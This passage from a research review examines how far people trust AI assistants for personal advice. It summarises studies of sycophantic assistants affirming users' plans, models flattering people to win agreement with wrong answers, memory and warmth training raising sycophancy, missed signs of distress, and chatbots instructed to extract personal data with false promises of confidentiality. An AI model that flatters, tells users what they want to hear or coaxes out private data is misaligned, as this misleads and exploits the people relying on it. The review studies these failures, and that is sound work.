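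People also had stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic assistant's advice than on advice from the other two versions. This is the closest these trials come to showing that people rely more on worse advice. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other versions' advice.

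However, no one determined which of the participants' plans were mistakes, and ending a friendship is sometimes the right choice. A sycophantic assistant also tends to recommend what the user already wants to do. If a man has decided to stop speaking to his brother and the assistant agrees, he may say he intends to follow its advice even though he would have done the same without it. His stated intention would then reflect his original plan more than his trust in the assistant.

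An agreeable assistant could also affect reliance by making a second opinion seem unnecessary. In a further experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a problem with the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough, and expected to need more effort to make a confidant understand. If they then don't talk to a friend, they lose a chance to hear that the advice was bad. Over the three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant spent no less time with others, but they may not have mentioned the problem.

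### Whether reliance grows with exposure

People in the five-day trial became slightly more willing to act on advice, but intentions to act did not rise over three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. The topics are a more likely explanation for this difference than a long relationship or the chatbot's memory. Participants in the three-week trial chose their topics from a list of 16, so the tasks did not become steadily easier to act on. This makes it more plausible that the rise in the five-day trial came at least partly from the sequence of topics. A long relationship can't explain the difference because the rise occurred in the shorter trial, and memory can't because willingness to act also rose among people whose chatbot kept no information.

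Reliance might also rise over the first few sessions and then level off, which would fit both results. Reported reliance grew over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial among people who discussed their own lives, but only relative to people who debated policy. Luettgau and colleagues found that experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. But their reliance may have come before their experience, as it may have for the heavy users in the Elon University poll.

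The three-week trial adds to Kirk and colleagues' evidence against the idea that people come to rely on a chatbot more because they feel understood. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, but their intentions to act on its advice did not rise. Feeling understood may influence whom people ask for advice, but it poorly predicts how their reliance changes from week to week.

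### What people mean by following advice

All these figures are self-reported. Participants who told Luettgau and colleagues they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report two to three weeks later that they had done so, which makes intentions some evidence of action. But the same people gave both answers, and they may have forgotten what they did, or said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

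A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how far someone followed the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension between eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. After seeing an AI recommendation, 81% changed their choices, and 95% of those who did moved towards the recommendation. If asked whether they had followed the advice, about 77% of participants could therefore have said yes, close to the 75.6% in the UK trial.

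Their choices changed much less than this suggests. People who revised their portfolios made only about half of the recommended adjustment. Choi and colleagues had also randomly given some participants a cautious recommendation and others a riskier one. The two groups' final portfolios differed 37% as much as the recommendations did; if everyone had copied the recommendation exactly, the figure would have been 100%. Both 77% and 37% are fair descriptions of how far people followed the advice, but only the 37% measures how much the advice changed their choices.

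Trust ratings can be just as misleading about behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied 572 people, most of whom had to decide how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, yet average donations did not differ significantly (£25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice).

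These results don't establish that trust in the AI had no effect on behaviour. When the advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisers' averaged £35.90, so people who followed either adviser exactly would have given nearly the same amount, however much more they trusted the AI. To find out whether trust affects behaviour, researchers need the trusted and less trusted advisers to recommend different things.

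Maier and colleagues also found that the AI adapted its advice to the person. When they put the decision to the model directly, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested less than half as much on average, and it affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for human advisers. A user who already planned to give £35, and did so after the AI suggested that amount, could truthfully say she had followed its advice, even though it hadn't changed her decision.

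## Whether people notice when an assistant is wrong

Users who trust a chatbot too much can correct themselves only if they find out when it was wrong. Testing whether they do requires questions with known answers, which rarely come up in conversations about marriages and careers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and four colleagues ran four experiments in which people discussed questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge with an adviser that sometimes argued for the wrong answer.

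### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. People got about half of the questions right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with the assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. Depending on the participant's group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

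In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, another 128 students got no feedback, and the three assistants were about equally persuasive (90%, 88% and 89%), even though one had given four wrong answers in a row.

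Those students had been unsure about the fifth question. For the third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. They also assigned feedback at random. About half the students had conversations, and the rest saw a one-line recommendation. The table shows how many of those who had conversations gave up their correct answer.

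| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so students without feedback again failed to distinguish a good adviser from a bad one. Students with feedback told the two apart, but the 67% who followed the good adviser got a wrong answer.

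Following the assistant was still reasonable. The researchers had picked the first four questions so that each student had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, all with confidence. A student in this group had therefore seen that the assistant was right on all four and she was right on only two. The feedback showed her how accurate the assistant had been but didn't help her notice that its latest answer was wrong.

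Even without feedback, people could sometimes resist a wrong answer. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But students who had resisted its false claims were no warier of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

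This resistance also depended on how confident people were. Across the experiments, true claims were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones among people who were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive among those who were 50% sure. People usually ask chatbots about things they don't know. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

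### High trust from the start

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. They recruited 386 US adults online, some of whom acted as advisers, and gave feedback to everyone who received advice. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. People already agreed more with the AI in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with them, 83% of people switched to the adviser's answer if it was an AI and 50% if it was a human.

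The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend answers they didn't understand, and the AI's messages were about four times as long as theirs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot's advice to a pharmacist's.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Reliance on the AI that had always been right rose only from 83% to 90%, which was not significant, while just 55% of participants followed the AI that had been right half the time on the last question. Trust may still grow a little, since another comparison found a rise from 74% to 90%, and reliance that starts at 83% has little room to increase. If reliance is already high on the first day, a month of confiding in a chatbot may cause harm by keeping reliance from falling after mistakes, and a study that tests only for a rise would miss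 this.

Of the tactics that Jones and colleagues identified in the transcripts, flattery had the strongest association with persuasion. The odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the AI's first message flattered the participant. If 60% of conversations without early flattery ended in agreement, for example, 79% of those with it would. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed to be starting to agree. Flattery also isn't necessary, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive when it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Asking about the participant's personal life, which comes closer to building a relationship, had no reliable association with success.

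These experiments do not show what happens after weeks of confiding in a chatbot. Each participant had a single session, conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute, and self-disclosure was not part of the task. The first three experiments included only students from one American university, and the fourth had no group without feedback. The researchers also instructed the AI to defend its assigned answer as persuasively as it could. An assistant that is simply mistaken may argue less forcefully, and no ordinary assistant is wrong every time.

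They also paid nothing for correct answers, so participants may not have tried very hard. Payment would probably have helped only partly. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold judgement. Rewarding accuracy led them to seek the advice less and answer more accurately, but they still withheld judgement far less often than people who had no AI, and users who no longer feel unsure have little reason to check.

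### When a user learns that personal advice was bad

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory may come late, have several possible explanations or never come at all. All three problems can affect feedback on personal advice.

If a chatbot tells a woman to take too much of a medicine, she may feel ill that evening and suspect the dose, or she may blame the illness she is treating. Damage to her kidneys might not show until a blood test months later. If the dose is too low, her illness may linger, but she may not suspect the dose because illnesses often linger anyway. Often she will notice nothing and may take that as a sign that the advice was good. If a wrong dose caused noticeable symptoms 5% of the time, about 60% of users would notice nothing after ten wrong doses. But she can catch the error before taking the medicine if she checks the dose printed on the leaflet.

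A user who takes a chatbot's advice to confront her partner sees the result the same night, but it is hard to tell from that result whether the advice was bad. If the evening ends in shouting, the confrontation may have been a mistake or a good idea badly carried out, or the couple might have argued anyway. If she asks the chatbot what went wrong, it is assessing its own advice, whereas the students in the experiments got their feedback from someone else.

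Advice to leave a job takes even longer to judge. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot's advice to leave was bad, and that a new job disappoints people half the time after bad advice and 30% of the time after good advice. If her new job disappoints her, the chance that the advice was bad rises only to 29%. She would need to change jobs on the chatbot's advice several times to learn much about its reliability, but few people change jobs that often, and she will probably be using a different model by the next time.

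Some users find out that an assistant was wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some people had sent personal messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Rereading the message or seeing the reply may give people clearer feedback than they get on most relationship advice.

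The classifiers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. This figure is a poor measure of how often people discover bad advice, because the researchers could see regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. Users' ratings don't measure this well either, because people generally give them before they have seen how the advice turned out. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found higher approval than average where Claude risked distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions.

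### Learning over many answers

People can learn to recognise individual errors if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people 50 predictions from an AI that was right half the time. Each prediction came with a confidence score, and participants judged whether it was correct and immediately found out. The group with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers over the first ten predictions. By the last ten, they had learned how confident this AI had to be before they should trust its answer, and they accepted only 19% of the wrong answers while still accepting 92% of the right ones.

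The whole task took about nine minutes, but few people who confide in a chatbot would get 50 clear verdicts on its advice in a lifetime. The AI's confidence in the task was also informative, whereas a user can't learn anything from the tone of a chatbot that sounds equally sure about everything. Misleading confidence is even harder to interpret. In a group where higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

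Other research suggests that people revise their trust slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used an AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each of ten rounds per task, they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

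The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much each new result should change a person's belief. Someone who expects 80% accuracy, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen eight right answers out of ten, should lower her estimate to 8/11, or 73%, after one wrong answer. On average, participants changed their estimates by about half as much as the rule implied, which would leave her at about 76%.

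That average combines two different responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved almost as far as Bayes' rule implied, and bigger surprises were more likely to produce a change. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that the belief stayed the same, because people may ignore small changes when they fill in a scale. Still, if chatbot users behave similarly, several minor disappointments could leave their stated trust unchanged.

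Beliefs also carried over between unrelated tasks. For every 10 points more accurate that people believed the AI to be at the end of one task, they expected it to be 3 or 4 points more accurate at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to start afresh for each task. That seems too strict, because a system's skill at one task is some evidence of its general ability. But carrying beliefs over could also lead someone who got good recipes from an AI to trust it too much about medicines, and in this experiment the AI was three times as accurate on one task as on another.

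### Errors after telling the assistant something

The experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to confiding, because the assistant asked half of the 180 participants two questions about their preferences before advising them. The tasks were everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Two of the three plans that each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by delivering a lock in two weeks to someone who needed it within one.

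| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt the assistant was better aligned with what they wanted, and they accepted more of its plans, both correct and faulty. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because their plans did fit their preferences better. But they were hardly any better at telling correct plans from faulty ones. The gap in acceptance between the two was 24 points for them and 22 for people who had not answered questions.

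The extra mistakes came mostly from the subjects that the assistant had asked about. People who had answered its questions accepted 60% of plans with an error in one of those subjects. They accepted 43% when the error was elsewhere, close to the 39% among people who had answered no questions. For example, people who had told the assistant what they wanted from a lock installation were less likely to notice that the lock would arrive too late. If the same holds for more intimate matters, users may be least likely to catch errors on the subjects they have confided about.

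General trust in the assistant did not differ between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. However, the disclosures were very slight, such as saying that one would rather install a lock oneself, and the whole study took about 17 minutes.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), a chatbot called Drew made friendly small talk with 120 people, asking about their lives and telling them about its own tastes. It then gave them a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from a web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by similar amounts, but Drew kept more of its credibility when it corrected itself. Its expertise rating then averaged 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 or 4.8 when the correction came from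 elsewhere.

After an outside correction, some participants grew suspicious of how friendly Drew had been. One said that Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant". This fits the theory that warmth makes an adviser seem competent, and it is weak evidence against the idea that people who have bonded with an adviser will explain away its errors.

People who reported disclosing more to Drew also changed their minds more when it corrected itself, with a correlation of 0.38. Judging from the published statistics, this is based on about 33 people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from nearly zero to above 0.6. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and every group had the small talk. Sen and Lee measured the bond but did not vary it. They told everyone about the error, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed it themselves.

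No experiment appears to have tested how people respond to known errors as a relationship develops over weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks, but the dilemmas they discussed had no known right answers. Akbulut and colleagues' paperclip task included bad suggestions, but only at the end of their five-day study.

### Feedback and questions as remedies

Feedback has the best evidence of any remedy here, but it is hardest to provide on the subjects people confide about most. A developer could show how often an assistant is right about medicines, but not how often it is right about a user's marriage. Biswas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, displaying a running score, such as eight out of ten factual answers verified, along with reliability indicators for each kind of task. A single score could backfire if users' confidence in checked facts carried over to personal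 advice that nobody can check. In the third experiment, a good record made the students more willing to give up a correct answer.

An assistant that corrects itself gives users some feedback, and in Drew's case people believed it. But an assistant can correct only the errors it detects, and a user who has seen it correct one mistake may assume that its other answers are right.

Another approach is to remove the advice, so that users have no bad advice to follow. Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026), in *Trust by Design*, built a chatbot for university students called CASELy. After a student writes about a difficult situation, it asks one open question at a time, based only on what she has said, and refuses to recommend or interpret anything. Zheng and colleagues' results don't count directly against this design, because their assistant's questions did harm only when faulty advice followed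 them.

The evidence that the design works is very limited. In a pilot with four students, the three who had the conversation rated their experience 1.5 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, and the one who did not gave a rating of 0. Hassan and colleagues did not measure reliance or calibration, so their claim that the design produces appropriate reliance is a hypothesis. One student said of the chatbot that whether or not you think correctly, "he tells you that you think correctly". Hassan and colleagues present this comment as evidence that the chatbot doesn't flatter people, but taken literally, it describes sycophancy. A user could leave such a conversation more confident in a bad plan even if the chatbot gave no advice.

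Asking questions may suit a user who is deciding whether to leave a job, since the decision depends largely on what she wants, but it doesn't answer a user who asks how many tablets to take. If the chatbot refuses to answer, that user might ask a pharmacist, or might ask another chatbot that will answer.

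## How reliable assistants are in personal conversation

If an assistant's answers get worse, users can end up overtrusting it even if their trust hasn't increased. This may happen in personal conversation because training an assistant to be warm may make it somewhat less accurate, and because what a user says about herself may make the assistant more likely to give the answer she hopes for.

### Warm models and factual errors

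In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model warmer makes it less accurate. They took 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

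The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four kinds of question. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine and averaged 7.4, well below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It did not change significantly when the user expressed closeness to the model, so a user's distress may reduce a warm model's accuracy more than affection does.

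Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, and the models generally lost about as much accuracy whether or not the researchers made the tone warmer. On common misconceptions, for example, a small Llama model's accuracy fell by 9 points in both cases.

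The two results may be compatible. The cold-style test used only larger models, and the smallest of the five warm models was the only one that lost general knowledge. It might therefore be that almost any extra training degrades a small model, while larger models degrade mainly when they are trained to be warm.

Shi and colleagues also trained models on warm replies to questions more like those in the tests. Accuracy on misconceptions and medical exam questions then stayed within 2 points of the original models' accuracy, but scores fell by 9 to 23 points on an honesty test, which measures whether a model contradicts its usual answers under pressure. Developers may therefore be able to make a model warm without reducing its knowledge, but find it harder to keep the model truthful under pressure.

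### Current models under pressure

The models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier, but current models also give in to users. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Another language model played a user who sent five messages and pressed for a preferred answer, for example by insisting or saying how anxious they were. A tested model failed if it gave in without good reason, praised the user too much or recommended something the evidence didn't support.

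Failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about a third of the failures were severe. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in conversations about science and technology. An assistant may therefore be more likely to tell a user what she wants to hear when she moves from asking about physics to asking about her husband.

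These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured scenarios in which another model had already failed. They also found that 94% of the failures came after the first reply, but 80% would have done so if failures were spread evenly across the five replies. Because the simulated user was designed to keep up the pressure, the result is better evidence that persistent pressure causes failures than that long conversations are harmful in themselves.

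An instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But with that instruction, Gemini failed to respond properly to users' feelings in 42% of the conversations that tested this, up from 5.5%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder. The researchers tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy did not make DeepSeek or Doubao more accurate when the user stated a false belief.

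### What the assistant knows about the user

Personal information can make an assistant more sycophantic even if the user doesn't pressure it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages that invited them to agree with something doubtful. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the failure rate by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it was no smaller when the stakes were high.

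A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the failure rate by 1.5 points, while equally long conversations containing personal material raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different user. A month of talk about recipes might therefore leave an assistant about as reliable as before, while a month of talk about a marriage could make it slightly less reliable. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a separate trial with a similar result, in which the earlier conversation's lean towards agreement or correction mattered more than its length.

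*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead of the profiles of invented people in that experiment. The researchers collected two weeks of conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each, then asked five models for personal advice with and without this material. A memory profile drawn from the conversations increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

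The way an assistant stores memories can also cause errors. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found that memory systems produced up to 40% more sycophancy than keeping the earlier conversation in the model's context. The main cause seemed to be that the systems saved snippets of what users had said but dropped the corrections. Suppose a woman says she thinks her two tablets are safe to take together, and the assistant explains that they aren't. If its memory keeps only her belief, it may agree with her a month later. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model defers to a user because its memory records that she claimed to be an expert.

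Information about a user's feelings can also make an assistant less likely to criticise them. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), Li, Menon and colleagues gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, presenting each post once as a stranger's story and once as the user's own. Depending on the model, 28% to 46% of the judgements that the stranger had acted wrongly disappeared when the story was presented as the user's. Some of this difference may arise because the researchers asked the models to evaluate the stranger but not the user.

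That objection doesn't apply to the next step, which kept the request the same and added that the user had been feeling lonely. On average, this raised the share of missing criticism by another 12.9 points. Saying that the user was joyful instead raised it by 7.8 points, so the effect wasn't limited to loneliness. An assistant told that a woman is lonely after a quarrel may therefore be less likely to mention her part in it.

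### Distress revealed a little at a time

People who confide in a chatbot over weeks seldom describe all their troubles in one message. In June and July 2026, Peart, Hafner and Rocher tested whether this affects the help people get (*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, 2026). With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine versions of an everyday conversation in which the user asked for help with tasks such as replying to a friend. Each version included five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as an apology for being slow after sleeping badly.

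The researchers either put all five signs in the user's 21st message or spread them over the conversation, then scored the model's reply to the 21st message. Two of the support workers had decided how strongly the model should respond, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside. The table shows how often each model met their standard.

| Model | Signs in one message | Signs spread out |
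|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The low figures have different causes. When the signs of distress were spread out, Grok 4.3 didn't acknowledge the user's distress at all in 57% of conversations. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71%, but the support workers usually expected a firmer response. The scoring may also have been harsh on models that responded early, because an assistant that urged the user to get help at the 11th message and didn't repeat the advice at the 21st would count as failing.

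The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions, memory and safety filters that commercial products may have. A memory feature could bring scattered warning signs together, or it could save the user's tasks and drop her remarks about sleep. The conversations were also far shorter than a month of confiding. Even so, a safety test that puts every warning sign in a single message could greatly overestimate how well an assistant protects long-term users.

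### When context helps

Assistants can also make good use of what users tell them. In some of Pulipaka and colleagues' test scenarios, the simulated user presented new evidence that justified a change of mind, and all eight models took it into account. A user who corrects an assistant's assumptions about her circumstances may therefore get better advice.

Emotional context can make the same model more honest but less accurate. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to questions, honesty scores rose by 5 to 24 points across all six models and variants they tested, but accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six. The original Llama model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering. A user who mentions despair while asking about her medication may welcome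 the referral but still need an answer to her question.

An assistant can accurately remember something that is no longer true. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed users of AI companions. Some felt more immersed when a companion remembered things without help. But when one user told her companion she wanted an iced drink, it reminded her not to have anything cold. This mistake does little harm with drinks but could be dangerous with a list of medicines. These studies show that assistants can use personal facts, but they don't measure whether a month of disclosures makes advice more accurate overall.

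### Moving between assistants

A user who has learned how far to trust one assistant may be badly wrong about another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only factual questions it fails to answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of these questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

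These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One guesses on 4% of the remaining 30 and the other on 59%. The first gives about one wrong answer and the second about 18, so about 98% of the first assistant's answers are right, compared with 80% of the second's. A user who learned to trust the first assistant's answers and expected the same accuracy from the second would overtrust the second by 18 points. People do carry over such impressions, as Hwang and colleagues found when companion-app users rated an unfamiliar chatbot.

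Someone used to an assistant that often guesses may also ignore good answers from a more careful one. The rates in these tests show that one general level of trust in "AI" can't be well calibrated for every assistant. They don't measure how often each model gives bad advice about a marriage, because the test questions are impersonal.

### When the assistant changes

The company can also change the assistant while someone is still using it. In February 2023, Replika's developer stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* that the change made users feel their companion was no longer the same individual. Users who felt this were more likely to mourn the old companion and to value the new one less.

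ChatGPT users had a similar experience when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then withdrew it again in February 2026. Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 social media posts about the first removal. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, others had formed a bond with it, and many objected to having no choice. People who post about losing a model are probably more attached to it than most users, so the posts don't show how common such feelings were.

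These users had relied on something that the company could take away. Their distress shows that they cared about consistency, but it doesn't show that the new model gave worse advice. Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that a better model could feel worse. If a company set Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritize accuracy, users would soon notice that it had become colder, but might not notice that it had stopped agreeing with their mistakes. Their trust could fall as the model became more reliable. Trust can also rise as a model becomes less reliable. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too eager to please.

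A user's experience with the old model is some evidence about the new one, because the same company made both, but she should give it less weight. Suppose she has checked 50 answers from the old model and found 45 right. She might count this as nine right answers out of ten from the new one. She would still expect 90% accuracy, but three wrong answers in a row should lower her estimate to 9/13, or 69%. If she gave the old record full weight, her estimate would fall only to 45/53, or 85%, and she would be slow to notice that the new model was worse. She can make this adjustment only if she knows the model has changed.

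### Scoring advice that has no single right answer

These comparisons are easier when an answer is clearly right or wrong. For advice about a marriage, researchers first have to decide what counts as reliable advice.

Researchers can ask experts to rate the advice, which is quick and accounts for details that a fixed rule would miss. But experts often disagree. Peart and colleagues' two support workers agreed on the expected reply in 15 of 18 cases, but they worked for the same service. Peart and colleagues also cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they gave different weight to safety, engagement and cultural context. If one expert thinks a woman should confront her husband and another thinks she should wait, their average rating is little evidence of whether the advice was good.

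A safety standard is more consistent because it defines in advance what a reply must or must not do. It can show that an assistant failed to respond to signs of abuse, but not that advice to stay in a marriage was wise. The UK trial's very low rate of harmful messages therefore doesn't show that the advice was good. A standard can also reward excessive caution. Peart and colleagues accepted any reply at least as strong as the support workers expected, so an assistant that set every task aside to discuss the user's safety would have scored perfectly.

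Researchers can also test whether an assistant gives the same judgement regardless of who asks, as Li and colleagues did with the Reddit posts. This reveals favouritism without anyone having to decide who was right in the quarrel. But an assistant could pass the test by giving everyone the same bad advice.

Later outcomes, such as whether users are glad they left a job, are the closest measure of what users care about. But one person's outcome is weak evidence about the advice, so researchers would need to randomly assign different advice to many people and follow them for months or years. The company may have replaced the model by then.

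## Whether users are right to trust that their disclosures stay private

A user relies on a chatbot's privacy as soon as she sends a message. She can check its advice before acting on it, for example by asking a pharmacist about a tablet, but she can't take back what she has written about her husband. After a month, the company may hold thirty evenings of such messages. A leak would then harm her much more than on the first day, even if she trusts the company no more than she did at the start.

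Whether a user's trust is justified depends on whom she expects not to read her disclosures. She may be right that her friends will never read the conversations but wrong to assume the same of the company's contractors.

### The confidant and the company

For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika. They distinguish between managing privacy with the chatbot (horizontal) and with the company that runs it (vertical). The distinction comes from research on social media, where a friend and the platform are separate parties, whereas every message on a companion app goes to both the chatbot and the company.

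Many of the users felt safer confiding in a companion than in a friend, because a chatbot doesn't know their friends and can't gossip. That belief is largely correct, but it doesn't cover what the company does with their disclosures. Some users also treated their disclosures as shared within the relationship. One described the information as a connection between the user, Replika and the company. Another was happy for the companion to share what it knew with "whatever tech family she feels comfortable with". Chiu and Foote call this "simulated co-ownership", because a chatbot can't negotiate what happens to a secret the way a friend can.

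Several of these users withheld their full names or photos from the company, and some used false names or separate email addresses. Others were resigned to losing control of their data. Several worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much, because their companion would then have no memory of them. All 15 were active users, so the interviews did not include anyone who had quit over privacy.

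Trust in the chatbot can also affect beliefs about the company. In the 21 interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, a few people assumed that the developers of empathetic chatbots would protect their data better. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect themselves. *Decoding User Disclosure Intentions in Generative AI* (Niu, Mazhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar association in a survey of 1,034 Chinese users. Those who saw AI as empathetic trusted it more and were more willing to disclose, though a survey can't show which of these came first. Kirk and colleagues' measure of comfort with disclosing over a month is also ambiguous, because people can feel comfortable with a chatbot without having thought about the company.

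### Chatbots designed to extract personal data

An experiment at King's College London tested whether people notice when a chatbot is trying to collect their data. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each combining one of three language models with one of four sets of instructions. The ordinary chatbots just conversed. The "direct" ones kept asking for personal information, and the "user-benefit" ones answered the person's question before asking. The "reciprocal" ones also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Participants learned the experiment's purpose only afterwards.

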